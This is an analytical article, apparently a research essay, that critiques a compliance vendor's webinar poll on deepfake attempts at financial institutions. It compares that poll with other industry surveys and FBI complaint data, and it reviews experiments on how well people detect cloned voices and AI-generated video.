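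The standard warning about badly drawn samples comes from the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine Literary Digest sent out 10 million straw ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner, while George Gallup's more carefully controlled poll got it right. Baker and colleagues point out that the Digest had been right in every presidential election from 1920 to 1932, so a badly drawn sample can give good answers for years, and nobody can tell from the survey's own results when it has stopped doing so.

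AAPOR tells pollsters to claim only what their sampling method supports about a wider population. By that standard, Tandem could describe its 85 respondents and perhaps, cautiously, its own audience, but not "organizations" in general, let alone US financial institutions.

### What respondents could know

With four possible answers, the percentage also depends heavily on how one counts the 20 people who answered neither yes nor no.

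| Treatment of the answers | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "yes", out of everyone | 21 of 85 | 25% |
| Leave out "don't know" and "prefer not to say" | 21 of 65 | 32% |
| Count every "don't know" as a yes | 39 of 85 | 46% |
| Count every "prefer not to say" as a yes as well | 41 of 85 | 48% |

Tandem's 25% counts respondents who didn't know as if their institutions had no incidents, which lowers the figure. The 32% is based on the assumption that incidents were as common at those institutions as at the rest. That is only a reasonable guess, and chance alone would give the 32% a range of 22% to 44%. Respondents who didn't know may work at large banks, where incidents are more likely and news of them spreads poorly. But news of a major loss tends to spread throughout a small institution, so not knowing there may mean that nothing dramatic happened.

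The true share could be higher than 46%, because that figure assumes that all 44 "no" answers are correct. A "no" can only mean that the respondent has not heard of an attempt. Nobody reports a deepfake that nobody detected, and one that software blocked may sit unread in a log. Respondents' lack of knowledge therefore lowers the figure by an amount that nobody can calculate from the answers.

Reluctance to disclose incidents would also make the figure too low. Two people preferred not to say, and others may have answered "no" because they were uncomfortable admitting an incident to a company that supplies their employer. Tandem itself worries that employees may keep quiet about attacks out of embarrassment or shame.

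The absence of a time limit creates a different problem, because readers of a news story will usually take "one in four" as a description of the present. It doesn't distort an estimate of how many institutions have *ever* had an incident, but that share can be much higher than the annual rate. If 9% of institutions with no previous incident had their first one each year, about a quarter of all institutions would have had one after three years (1 − 0.91³ is 24.6%). The 25% is therefore too high as an annual rate, possibly several times too high.

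Forgetting and staff turnover, however, lower the figure slightly, since someone who joined a bank last year may not know about a call in 2024. Because the poll set no time limit, it is also hard to compare with others. For example, *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey, covering only the last year, in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders reported a suspected incident.

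### Mistaken suspicion and the effect of the talk

Because respondents could answer yes on suspicion alone, some of the 21 yes answers may concern emails written by a person or calls in which the caller used their own voice. Such mistakes would inflate the one-in-four figure.

Even a low rate of mistakes could seriously distort the result, because so many institutions could make one. Suppose that 10 of the 85 institutions had noticed a real deepfake attempt and 11 of the other 75 wrongly suspected one. The poll would then show the 21 yes answers that Tandem found. Only 15% of those 75 institutions would have been wrong, but their mistakes would account for more than half of the reported incidents.

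The webinar may have made people more suspicious of odd past events. The invitation promised to teach viewers "what red flags to watch for". Someone who had just learned that a flat voice or an urgent request can be a sign of a deepfake might well remember a call from last spring. If Tandem ran the poll after the talk, this probably raised the number of yes answers, although some of those calls may have been real deepfakes. If Tandem ran it at the start, the effect would be weaker, but the audience had still read the invitation.

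Tandem does not say when during the webinar it asked its questions. AAPOR requires pollsters to publish any context that comes before a question and could reasonably be expected to influence the answers.

The talk could have had a larger effect on the 8%, because that figure measures managers' opinions of their staff. Half an hour of convincing fakes would probably weaken a manager's confidence, as would the invitation's warning that bad actors are getting harder to tell from trusted sources. Self-selection probably lowers the figure too, because a manager who trusts employees to spot every scam has less reason to attend. Both errors make institutions look less confident than they are, but neither is related to whether their employees can recognise a deepfake.

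### Tandem's commercial interest

A high incident figure and a low confidence figure are both good for Tandem's business, given what it sells. There is no sign that Tandem altered any answers, but a company's interest usually affects a survey through ordinary decisions about whom to ask, how to word the questions and which results to report.

In this case, most of those decisions raised the figure, or at least made it sound more serious. Tandem polled an audience it had recruited with a warning about deepfakes. It asked a broad question, which was bound to produce more yes answers than a narrow one about confirmed cases, and its commentary then described attempts as incidents. Each decision also has an innocent explanation. Polling one's own webinar is cheap and quick, and a company that wants to warn its customers early has good reason to ask about suspicions.

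Based on the poll, Tandem advises that institutions "should assume attempts are already occurring, regardless of whether they've been formally detected". That may be a sensible precaution, but it means that no result could have counted against buying the products. If only 5% had answered yes, Tandem could have presented this as evidence that the other 95% were missing the attacks.

Tandem published the exact wording of its incident question, the number of respondents and the share who said no (52%). Many companies that publish such polls leave out at least one of these, and without them nobody could criticise the result in detail. Tandem also didn't disguise a sales event as research, which AAPOR forbids, since the invitation openly offered to show how the company could help.

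### What a small poll can establish

These errors don't cancel out predictably, and whether the 25% is too high or too low depends largely on what counts as a deepfake. If AI-written emails count, almost every bank has probably received one, and the true share could be close to 100%. If only cloned voices and faked faces that reached an employee count, the true share might well be below 25%, because self-selection and mistaken suspicion would then matter more than unnoticed attempts.

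Baker and colleagues argue that self-selection, which affects polls like this one, does not automatically invalidate a survey's findings. They give the example of US trademark cases, in which lawyers survey shoppers passing through a mall. Courts know that these shoppers don't represent all buyers, but generally prefer their answers to the testimony of a few handpicked witnesses.

A poll like this is much better evidence that deepfake attempts happen than of how common they are. Even if each of the 21 suspicions had only a one in five chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 21 were wrong would be below 1%. So it is very likely that somebody in the audience worked at an institution that had faced a real deepfake attempt, in Tandem's broad sense of "deepfake". This is less of a discovery because FinCEN had already reported suspected deepfakes at US institutions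 in 2024, but the poll does suggest that the sort of people who attend a compliance company's webinar have become aware of such attempts.

The survey's 85 answers are enough for some purposes. A credit union deciding whether to spend an afternoon rehearsing its response to a fake call from the chief executive needs to know that such calls happen, and would probably make the same decision whether the national share was 10% or 40%. An insurer pricing deepfake cover would need to know which of those figures was closer to the truth, how many attempts an institution faces in a year and how many end in a loss, none of which can be established from the 85 answers.

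## How the figure compares with other surveys and official counts

Two larger surveys came out within two weeks of Wilson's article, and both gave higher figures than Tandem's 25%. The research and advisory firm Gartner published one on 22 September. According to *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* (Poireault, 2026), Gartner asked 297 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other senior cybersecurity leaders about incidents in the previous 12 months. 41% reported a social engineering incident involving a deepfake in an audio call with an employee, and 36% reported one in a video call.

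Pindrop, a US company that sells deepfake detection software, followed on 28 September with a survey of more than 250 US security leaders. Palmer reports that 74% of them had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. A reader of that month's news could have concluded that a quarter, two fifths or three quarters of organisations had faced a deepfake, depending on which survey they saw.

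Surveys from 2024 differ just as widely, with figures from about 10% to 53%. Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, cites a survey by the website business.com in which just over 10% of companies reported deepfake fraud attempts. ABA Banking Journal's *Many businesses report being targeted by deepfake fraud* (2024) gives 9.6% for a survey by Trustmi, which sells payment security software. The consulting firm Deloitte reported 25.9% in *Generative AI and the fight for trust* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported on a survey by Medius, a finance software company, in which 53% of senior finance executives had experienced attempted deepfake scams.

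Three more surveys cover banks or fraud specialists, but their questions are mostly about whether attacks are increasing. Axios' *Financial sector most susceptible to AI-powered cyberattacks* describes one run by the security company Deep Instinct. SAS's *Deepfake fraud surges* (2026) covers one that the software company ran with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). BioCatch's *World banking leaders see AI agents as industry’s greatest vulnerability* (2026) covers a survey of managers at banks in 25 countries. BioCatch sells software that looks for fraud in the way customers type and move the mouse.

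| Survey | Who answered | When | Period covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 85 people at financial institutions, in a webinar | Probably 2026 | No limit | Suspected or confirmed attempt | 25% |
| Pindrop | Over 250 US security leaders | Published September 2026 | 12 months | Suspected attack | 74% |
| Gartner 2026 | 297 senior cybersecurity leaders | March to May 2026 | 12 months | Incident in an audio call; in a video call | 41%; 36% |
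| Gartner 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | March to May 2025 | 12 months | Incident in an audio call; in a video call | 43%; 37% |
| Deloitte | 2,190 executives, in a webcast | May 2024 | 12 months | Incident targeting financial and accounting data | 26% |
| Medius | 1,533 senior finance executives in the US and UK | Published 2024 | – | Attempted scam | 53% |
| Trustmi | Finance professionals in five sectors | Published August 2024 | – | Deepfake attack aimed at payment fraud | 9.6% |
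| Deep Instinct | 500 cybersecurity experts at companies with 1,000 or more employees | April 2025 | 12 months | A rise in deepfake attacks | 55% in finance, 43% elsewhere |
| ACFE and SAS | 713 anti-fraud professionals worldwide | Published 2026 | Two years | A rise in deepfake social engineering | 77% |
| BioCatch | 1,440 managers at banks | Published June 2026 | Year on year | A rise in fraud attempts of every kind | 81% |

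The last three results can't be compared with the others because they measure the share of people who think attacks have increased, not the share who have experienced one.

### Deloitte's webcast

Deloitte's 25.9% is weaker support for Tandem's 25% than its sample size suggests, because the respondents to both surveys were self-selected. Deloitte collected about 26 times as many answers, but they came from viewers of a webcast about generative AI and trust on 21 May 2024.

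The two polls' results also match only if respondents who couldn't answer are counted as having had no incidents. Among Deloitte's 2,190 respondents, 15.1% reported one incident, 10.8% reported more than one, 37.3% reported none and 36.8% chose "don't know / not applicable". Without those who couldn't answer, 41% of Deloitte's respondents reported an incident, compared with 32% of Tandem's.

Deloitte also asked a narrower question. It covered only incidents within a 12-month period that targeted financial and accounting data, though at organisations of every kind. The two polls asked different questions in different industries, two years apart, and happened to produce nearly the same number. If Tandem had asked Deloitte's question, probably a good deal less than 25% of its respondents would have reported an incident.

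Deloitte reworded its result much as Tandem did. It asked about incidents "targeting financial and accounting data" but called them "deepfake financial fraud incidents" in its press release, *Half of Executives Expect More Deepfake Attacks on Financial and Accounting Data* (2024). Deloitte does say on its slides that the results apply only to the participants and that it did not validate their answers.

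### Why the results differ so much

Chance explains little of the gap. If Pindrop's respondents were a random sample of 250, the true share would lie between about 68% and 79%, well above Tandem's range of 17% to 35%. The gap is harder to explain because Tandem's question covered incidents from any time, while Pindrop's covered only a limited period.

Differences in wording probably don't explain the gap between Tandem's figure and Pindrop's 74%, because both surveys counted suspected incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, describes Pindrop's figure as leaders who "have encountered or suspect" an attack, which is about as broad as Tandem's "suspected or confirmed".

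Differences in wording probably do matter when comparing Pindrop with Gartner, which asked about incidents. In the same Gartner survey, 79% of respondents reported at least one incident of email phishing or a related email fraud in 12 months. It is hard to believe that the other 21% ran security for organisations that received no phishing emails all year. They must have taken "incident" to mean something more serious than an email that was simply deleted, and they presumably applied the same standard to deepfakes. Gartner's 41% therefore probably leaves out many failed attempts that Tandem's question would have included.

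Pindrop's 74% would make deepfake attacks almost as widespread as phishing incidents, at 79%. It is also close to a figure for payments fraud from the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body for corporate finance and treasury staff. AFP (2026) found that 76% of US organisations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, by any method. It would be surprising if deepfakes, even if common, had reached nearly as many organisations as all payments fraud combined. Many of Pindrop's respondents probably had little more than a suspicion of a deepfake attack.

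Gartner (2025) reported in a press release that 62% of organisations had "experienced a deepfake attack", but in its notes from a London conference that week, Gartner (2025) described the same 62% as having had "at least one minor incident". The figure is higher than those for audio and video because it also covers attacks on automated face or voice checks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* explains.

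KPMG (2026) surveyed 251 Canadian business leaders whose companies had all experienced fraud in the past year, and 24% had encountered calls in an executive's cloned voice. That share is close to the US survey's one in four, but if a third of Canadian companies had experienced fraud, it would come to 8% of companies in general.

A vague term can also raise a result. Modulate's *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents faced "sophisticated voice attacks" in a year. That term would include a call from a confident person with a stolen account number, even if no AI was involved. Modulate, which sells software that analyses voice calls, surveyed 154 US professionals in industries including banks and credit unions.

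Trustmi's figure of 9.6% for deepfakes may be too low for the opposite reason. The survey's headline result is that 22% of respondents were targets, which is roughly the sum of the 9.6% for deepfakes and 12.3% for executive impersonation. Each respondent therefore seems to have been counted in only one category. A call in the chief executive's cloned voice belongs in both, and some respondents may have put it under impersonation.

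The size of the organisations could account for much of the rest. Suppose that in any group of 100 employees there is a 5% chance each year that somebody reports a suspected deepfake. A credit union with 100 employees would then have a 5% chance of an incident, a company with 1,000 employees a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one with 3,000 a 79% chance. The risk per employee is the same in all three, but these invented figures span a wider range than the survey results in the table. Deep Instinct excluded companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Most US banks and credit unions are much smaller than that, so they can learn little about their own chances from surveys of large companies.

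Survey results also depend on the respondents' jobs. A CISO sees reports from the whole organisation, whereas 21% of Tandem's respondents, and a larger share of Deloitte's, couldn't say whether there had been an incident. Surveys of security leaders should miss fewer real attempts, but these leaders may also be quicker to judge something to be an attempt because their budgets depend on threats.

A high figure would help nearly every company behind these surveys sell its products or services. This includes Gartner, whose clients pay for advice on new threats. But commercial interest does not predict the results very well. Trustmi had as much to gain as Medius but published a figure less than a fifth as large. Sponsors have more influence over which number goes in the headline. Trustmi, for example, led with the 22%.

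Medius' results raise a different doubt because the reported share of victims is so high. Fortune reports that 53% had faced attempted scams and 43% admitted to having fallen victim. If both figures are shares of all respondents, about four in five of the targeted companies were deceived at least once, which would be an extremely high success rate for any kind of fraud. If the 43% covers only the targeted companies, victims make up 23% of all respondents, which is still high.

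None of this shows whether financial institutions face more deepfakes than other organisations do. In Deep Instinct's survey, the only one here that compares them directly, 45% of financial firms had faced an AI-powered cyberattack in the last 12 months, against 38% in other industries. The margin of error on that difference would be almost nine points even in the best case, where the 500 respondents were a random sample split evenly between the two groups. The seven-point gap could easily be chance, despite Axios' headline that the sector is the "most susceptible".

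### Surveys of preparedness

Tandem's other headline result was that only 8% had high confidence in their staff. The ACFE and SAS survey produced a similar figure, with 7% of anti-fraud professionals considering their organisations more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-driven fraud. Confidence was much higher in Deloitte's results, where 46.5% were confident in their organisation's ability to manage deepfake threats to its financial data and 20.1% were not confident.

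The answer scales explain much of the difference in confidence. Deloitte offered a choice between confident and not confident, so people with moderate confidence presumably chose the first. The Tandem figure and the ACFE and SAS figure leave these people out, because they count only answers above the middle of the scale. The questions also differ, since Tandem asked about employees while Deloitte and ACFE asked about whole organisations.

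Palmer reports that 93% of Pindrop's respondents were concerned that their organisation was not prepared, and Pogorelec reports that only 10% had defences built specifically for deepfakes. Yet 74% believed that defences would improve faster than the attacks. Thirty-seven percent thought that a single deepfake attack could put a company like theirs out of business.

Deloitte also asked which main tool organisations were using to prepare their workforce. Messages to staff about new threats came first with 22.1%, followed by training with 19%, new policies with 10.8% and detection technology with 7.4%, while 9.9% had done nothing. Confidence was higher at organisations that had done something (60.1%) than at those that had not (24.3%), but this doesn't show that the preparation worked.

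### Whether attacks are increasing

Gartner's surveys are the best available test of whether deepfake incidents are increasing, because the company asked similar questions in the same months of 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 survey, 43% of 302 leaders reported a deepfake incident in an audio call and 37% in a video call (*Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks*, 2025). The 2026 figures were slightly lower, at 41% and 36%.

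For two random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference in the audio figures would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43\times 0.57}{302}+\frac{0.41\times 0.59}{297}}\approx 0.040$$

The change of minus two points therefore has a 95% range of about minus 10 to plus 6 points. The result for video is almost the same. These ranges allow for a moderate rise or fall, but not a doubling. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* gives the 2025 figures as 44% and 36%, which makes no real difference to these results.

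Gartner's respondents were not a random sample either, and the two groups may have differed. More importantly, the question was whether an organisation had at least one incident, so a company that had one fake call in 2025 and fifty in 2026 would count once in each year. The surveys suggest that deepfake calls did not spread to many more organisations between the two years, but they don't show whether the organisations already affected got more of them.

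Gartner's two headline figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 figure of 62% includes attacks on automated identity checks. Poireault's article opens with the other figure, "almost half" of CISOs, so a careless comparison would show a fall.

In the ACFE and SAS survey, 77% of respondents saw a "slight-to-significant" increase in deepfake social engineering over two years, but that range is too broad to show how steep the rise was. Attacks could have grown tenfold, or most people could have noticed one or two more. Between 72% and 75% saw an increase in each of the other types of AI fraud that SAS lists, although consumer scams, forged documents and fake video fed into identity checks are very different crimes. Perhaps all four rose at the same time, but the answers may also reflect a general impression that AI fraud is getting worse, which anyone who reads the trade press would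 have.

In Deep Instinct's results, more financial firms reported a rise in deepfake attacks (55%) than reported facing any AI-powered cyberattack (45%), and the same was true in other industries (43% and 38%). Unless respondents thought that deepfakes don't count as AI-powered attacks, some of them reported a rise in deepfake attacks even though their own organisation had not faced one.

BioCatch's press release gives no figures on deepfakes, though it has some on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The share of BioCatch's respondents who reported increasing fraud attempts rose from 71% in 2025 to 81% in 2026, but this covers all fraud.

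AFP's survey for the previous year provides a small piece of evidence in the other direction. It covered business email compromise, fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message leads an employee to send money or data. AFP (2025) reported that cases in which the fraudster posed as a senior executive, the kind of person attackers are supposed to be cloning, fell by eight points to 49%. The figure is for 2024, though, and criminals may have switched to posing as suppliers, which rose slightly to 60%.

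### The "twentyfold increase"

The twentyfold growth figure in Wilson's article comes from the speech by Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. A footnote in the speech cites a press release by Signicat, a European company that sells digital identity checks. Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025) reprints that release, which attributes the number to a Signicat report on identity fraud.

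Most of Signicat's report describes a survey. Fintech News Switzerland explains that the polling company Censuswide questioned 1,206 fraud decision-makers at financial institutions in seven European countries in March and April 2024. The 2,137% figure comes instead from Signicat's own experience of detecting fraud, in which deepfakes rose from 0.1% of fraud attempts in 2021 to 6.5% in 2024.

The source measured deepfakes as a share of the fraud that Signicat caught. That share can rise without deepfakes becoming more common. Signicat may have become better at spotting them or taken on customers who attract them, and a fall in other kinds of fraud would also raise the share.

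Insurance Times, in its account of the Signicat report, describes attempts in which fraudsters hold a mask or a screen with a deepfake up to the camera, or feed corrupted input into the process of checking a new customer. These attempts resemble the forged identities in FinCEN's alert. They do not include fake calls from a finance director to a bank employee, which would never pass through Signicat's systems.

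An increase of 2,137% means multiplying by about 22, which Barr rounded to twenty. But going from 0.1% to 6.5% means multiplying by 65, an increase of 6,400%. RFID Journal's *AI Fraud Attempts with Deepfakes Spike in Last Three Years* quotes a statement by Pinar Alpay, Signicat's chief product and marketing officer, that includes both the 2,137% increase and the rise from 0.1% to 6.5%. Rounding can't account for the difference, because a 2,137% increase that ends at 6.5% starts at 0.29%, which rounds to 0.3%.

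The 2,137% and the 65-fold rise seem more likely to conflict because of a mistake in the calculation or in one of the percentages than because they measure different things. If the first were the growth in the number of deepfake attempts and the second the growth in their share of all fraud attempts, both could be correct, but total fraud attempts would have fallen by about two thirds in three years. Signicat reported that fraud was increasing.

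Barr left out these details. He described a share as a number of attacks, one European company's data as deepfake attacks in general, and a period that ended in 2024 as "the last three years". Wilson's Canadian readers then saw the claim with the Federal Reserve's authority behind it. Barr cited the source, and deepfake identity fraud probably increased a lot from a very low level in 2021. But the "twentyfold increase" doesn't show how fast attacks on US banks have grown.

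Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projected 495% rise over 2025. The identity company Shufti calculated this figure from data on fraud attempts. As a projection, it is weaker evidence than a count.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related crime

Official counts don't depend on self-selected webinar viewers, but they have other problems. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where anyone can report an online crime. It gives a total for AI-related complaints in 2025, but IC3 did not record these in earlier years, so there are no earlier figures to show a trend.

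The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of about a million complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The table lists some of the crime types. Its last column, calculated from the FBI's totals, compares AI-related losses with all losses to the same crime.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
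|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses. In these scams, criminals may use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. The victims are mostly private individuals, not institutions. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or 39% of all AI-related losses.

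Business email compromise is the FBI category closest to what Tandem's audience fears. It includes cloned voices used to request wire transfers and AI-written emails from a supposed chief executive. The FBI received only 135 such complaints nationwide, across all industries. If Tandem's "one in four" held nationally, about 2,100 banks and credit unions would have faced an attempt.

These numbers are compatible, because a credit union that hangs up on a suspicious caller has lost nothing and has little reason to file a complaint, and because Tandem's figure had no time limit. The gap suggests that very few of the attempts counted in surveys lead to a loss that someone reports to the FBI as involving AI. Those losses average $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole.

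The count of 135 business email compromise complaints may be somewhat too low. The crime types in the FBI's table of AI complaints add up to about 13,500, which leaves almost 8,900 of the 22,364 complaints unaccounted for. If business email compromise were equally common among the remaining complaints, the total would be about 220.

Pindrop's survey is harder to reconcile with the FBI's data. About a quarter of the organisations with a suspected attack put the cost at $1 million or more. In a sample of 250, that would be around 46 organisations with combined costs of at least $46 million. This is more than the FBI recorded nationwide for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. Pindrop counted staff time and remediation, and companies often don't report their losses, but a few hundred respondents would still have to account for a remarkably large share of the national damage.

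The FBI counts any complaint as "AI related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The victim doesn't need proof that AI was used, and the AI doesn't need to have produced a fake person. The count could include someone who lost their savings to a website that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if a human wrote all of the site's text.

On the other hand, victims who never realise that AI was involved don't mention it, as the FBI notes when it compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment fraud. The more convincing a voice clone is, the less likely its victim is to report it as one. Many victims also never contact the FBI.

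SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article on the report, concludes that the $893 million is "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right for crimes that involved AI in any way, but less clearly right for deepfakes, because the total also includes chatbot messages and passing mentions of AI. SecureWorld goes too far when it describes the $30 million in business email compromise as having a "confirmed AI component", since the FBI's definition requires only a reference to AI.

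### Samples that could do better

A trade body or a supervisor could measure incidents at US institutions more reliably than a software company can. Of the surveys described here, AFP's annual survey comes closest to this. Its 2026 edition, which the bank Truist underwrote, lists the impact of deepfakes on payment systems among the full report's topics (AFP, 2026). But AFP surveys finance and treasury staff, most of whom work for companies that use banks, so its results mainly describe the banks' customers.

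Supervisors are better placed than vendors to survey financial institutions, because the FDIC and the NCUA already hold complete lists of the banks and credit unions they insure. A supervisor could draw institutions at random, send the questions to whoever keeps the incident log, and accept one answer from each institution. It could also ask separately about attempts, confirmed incidents and losses in the last 12 months. Existing reporting duties are no substitute for such a survey. Barr called on banks to meet theirs promptly, but the federal rule on computer-security incidents covers serious disruptions, so it doesn't require banks to report a strange phone call.

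Such a survey would not have to be large. If the true share were about 25%, answers from roughly 290 randomly chosen institutions would give a margin of error of five percentage points. Gartner surveyed slightly more people than that. The main difficulty would be getting the chosen institutions to answer, including those with nothing to report.

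## Whether employees can recognise a deepfake

The 8% in Tandem's poll reflects respondents' opinions of their colleagues. Researchers have measured people's confidence in their own judgement and how often they are right, mostly among students and paid volunteers rather than bank staff. The results suggest that the few highly confident respondents were the most likely to be mistaken.

### Hits and false alarms

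In a typical experiment, people hear or watch a series of clips, about half of them fake, and label each one real or fake. Researchers often report overall accuracy, the share of labels that are right. This combines two rates that a bank would want to know separately. The hit rate is the share of fakes labelled fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips labelled fake. Someone who labels every clip fake has a hit rate of 100%, and someone who labels every clip real has a hit rate of zero, but both have an overall accuracy of about 50%.

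The share of fakes people catch can also mislead if it is reported without the share of genuine videos they wrongly suspect. In *DF26* (2026), a test of how well people and software detect recent AI video, participants caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper calls "barely above chance". But they suspected only 24% of the genuine videos. Had they been guessing, they would have suspected real and fake videos equally often, so they did a good deal better than chance.

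*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its abstract reports an average accuracy of 55.5% overall, 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio, and concludes that people perform at chance level. That conclusion is too strong for audio, where the average comes from only eight results and its interval runs from 38% to 83%. This range is consistent with guessing, but also with listeners being right four times out of five.

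### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 220 people's voices from each person's responses to two prompts. Their 300 listeners knew that some clips were fake and had heard two examples each of real and cloned voices. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones but mistook 32.6% of the genuine voices for clones. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

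Another 304 listeners, who didn't know that AI was involved, heard pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same person. This task is closer to what employees do when a caller claims to be the chief executive. The median listener judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

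Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also used ElevenLabs in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, but found that listeners had almost no ability to recognise clones. Fifty British listeners identified 42% of the clones and mistook 38% of the human voices for clones. In a second experiment, which included some more obviously artificial voices, the figures were 30% and 28%.

The two teams prepared their recordings differently, which may explain the gap. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, used only single sentences read aloud, and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips. Barrington and colleagues included unscripted speech, which people judged more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones.

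Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That seems sensible, but they made their unscripted clones by having software read a transcript aloud. An attacker who talks through voice-changing software hesitates naturally and can answer the questions.

The largest of these experiments is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about genuine speech and the output of 138 speech systems. They identified 71.2% of the fakes but also judged 35.9% of the genuine clips to be fake. In a 2021 version with older fakes, the figures were 72.9% and 27.3%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but haven't become worse at hearing signs of synthesis.

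That doesn't quite follow, because people who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes. A standard measure of the ability to tell two things apart, whatever a person's general level of suspicion, is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means no ability at all. By this measure the players fell from about 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. So the newer fakes were probably harder to tell from real speech, and extra suspicion kept the hit rate up. Some of the genuine recordings were also new, though, which could account for part of the change. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for criminals to use.

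Few of these experiments resemble a fraudulent call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer by playing the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them in AI voices, to 22 people in the United States. Participants were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than chance. But participants could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. The average *d′*, a measure of how well listeners distinguished AI voices from human ones, was near zero, which is stronger evidence that they couldn't tell the difference. The AI voices were generic, not clones of particular people.

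The evidence is mixed on whether employees who talk to the chief executive every day are better than strangers at recognising a deepfake of that executive. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 studies of cloned voices and found that accuracy was often between 60% and 80%. But in one of those studies, people recognised the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. The deceived bank manager in the United Arab Emirates had also spoken to the real executive before. In contrast, a study of fake political speeches found that people detected more fakes when they knew the speaker's voice or the content.

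### Faces and video

The *DF26* participants were an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, who watched muted five-second clips. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections, but only 52.6% of the new ones. Their suspicion of genuine videos hardly changed, so the drop seems to be due to the better fakes.

How well participants spotted deepfakes depended heavily on the software used to make them. Participants caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from a still image of a real person. They also suspected 24% of genuine videos, so they could barely tell these LTX fakes from real ones.

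Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested whether 87 people could recognise AI-made clips of historical scenes, films and nature. Participants caught 43% of the videos that AI made from a written description, and suspected 36% of the real ones. They caught 79% of the videos made from a still image, although this type was generally harder to recognise in *DF26*. Neither experiment included a conversation. Software that swaps faces in a live meeting may leave more visible flaws because it has to work in real time, but an employee in the meeting can't replay the video.

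The table compares experiments that reported both rates. The last column is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect recognition.

| Experiment | Participants | Fakes caught | Genuine clips suspected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, voices | 1,768 | 71% | 36% | 35 |
| *DF26*, recent video | About 118 | 53% | 24% | 29 |
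| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 300 | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video from text | 87 | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | 50 | 30% | 28% | 2 |

### When nobody expects a fake

All the participants in the table knew that some clips were fake, but an employee answering the phone has no such warning. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, tested people who had not been warned. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the experiment was about the usability of voice messages. Each person played a game over WhatsApp in which a narrator sent five voice messages. Each message contained three statements about a country, and the player had to find the false one. One of the five messages used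 a clone of the narrator's voice.

Only one player (3.2%) noticed the voice clone, although the researchers had asked the players to report anything out of the ordinary. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation* (Prudký, Firc and Malinka, 2023), reports that nobody reacted during the conversation. Once the players learned that one message was fake, 83.9% picked it out. The clone was not especially good; twelve experts rated its quality 3 out of 5 on average.

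This is some of the most relevant evidence for a bank, although the sample was small and nothing was at stake. A request to move money might make people listen more carefully than a wrong fact about India would. It might also make them think about the payment instead of the voice.

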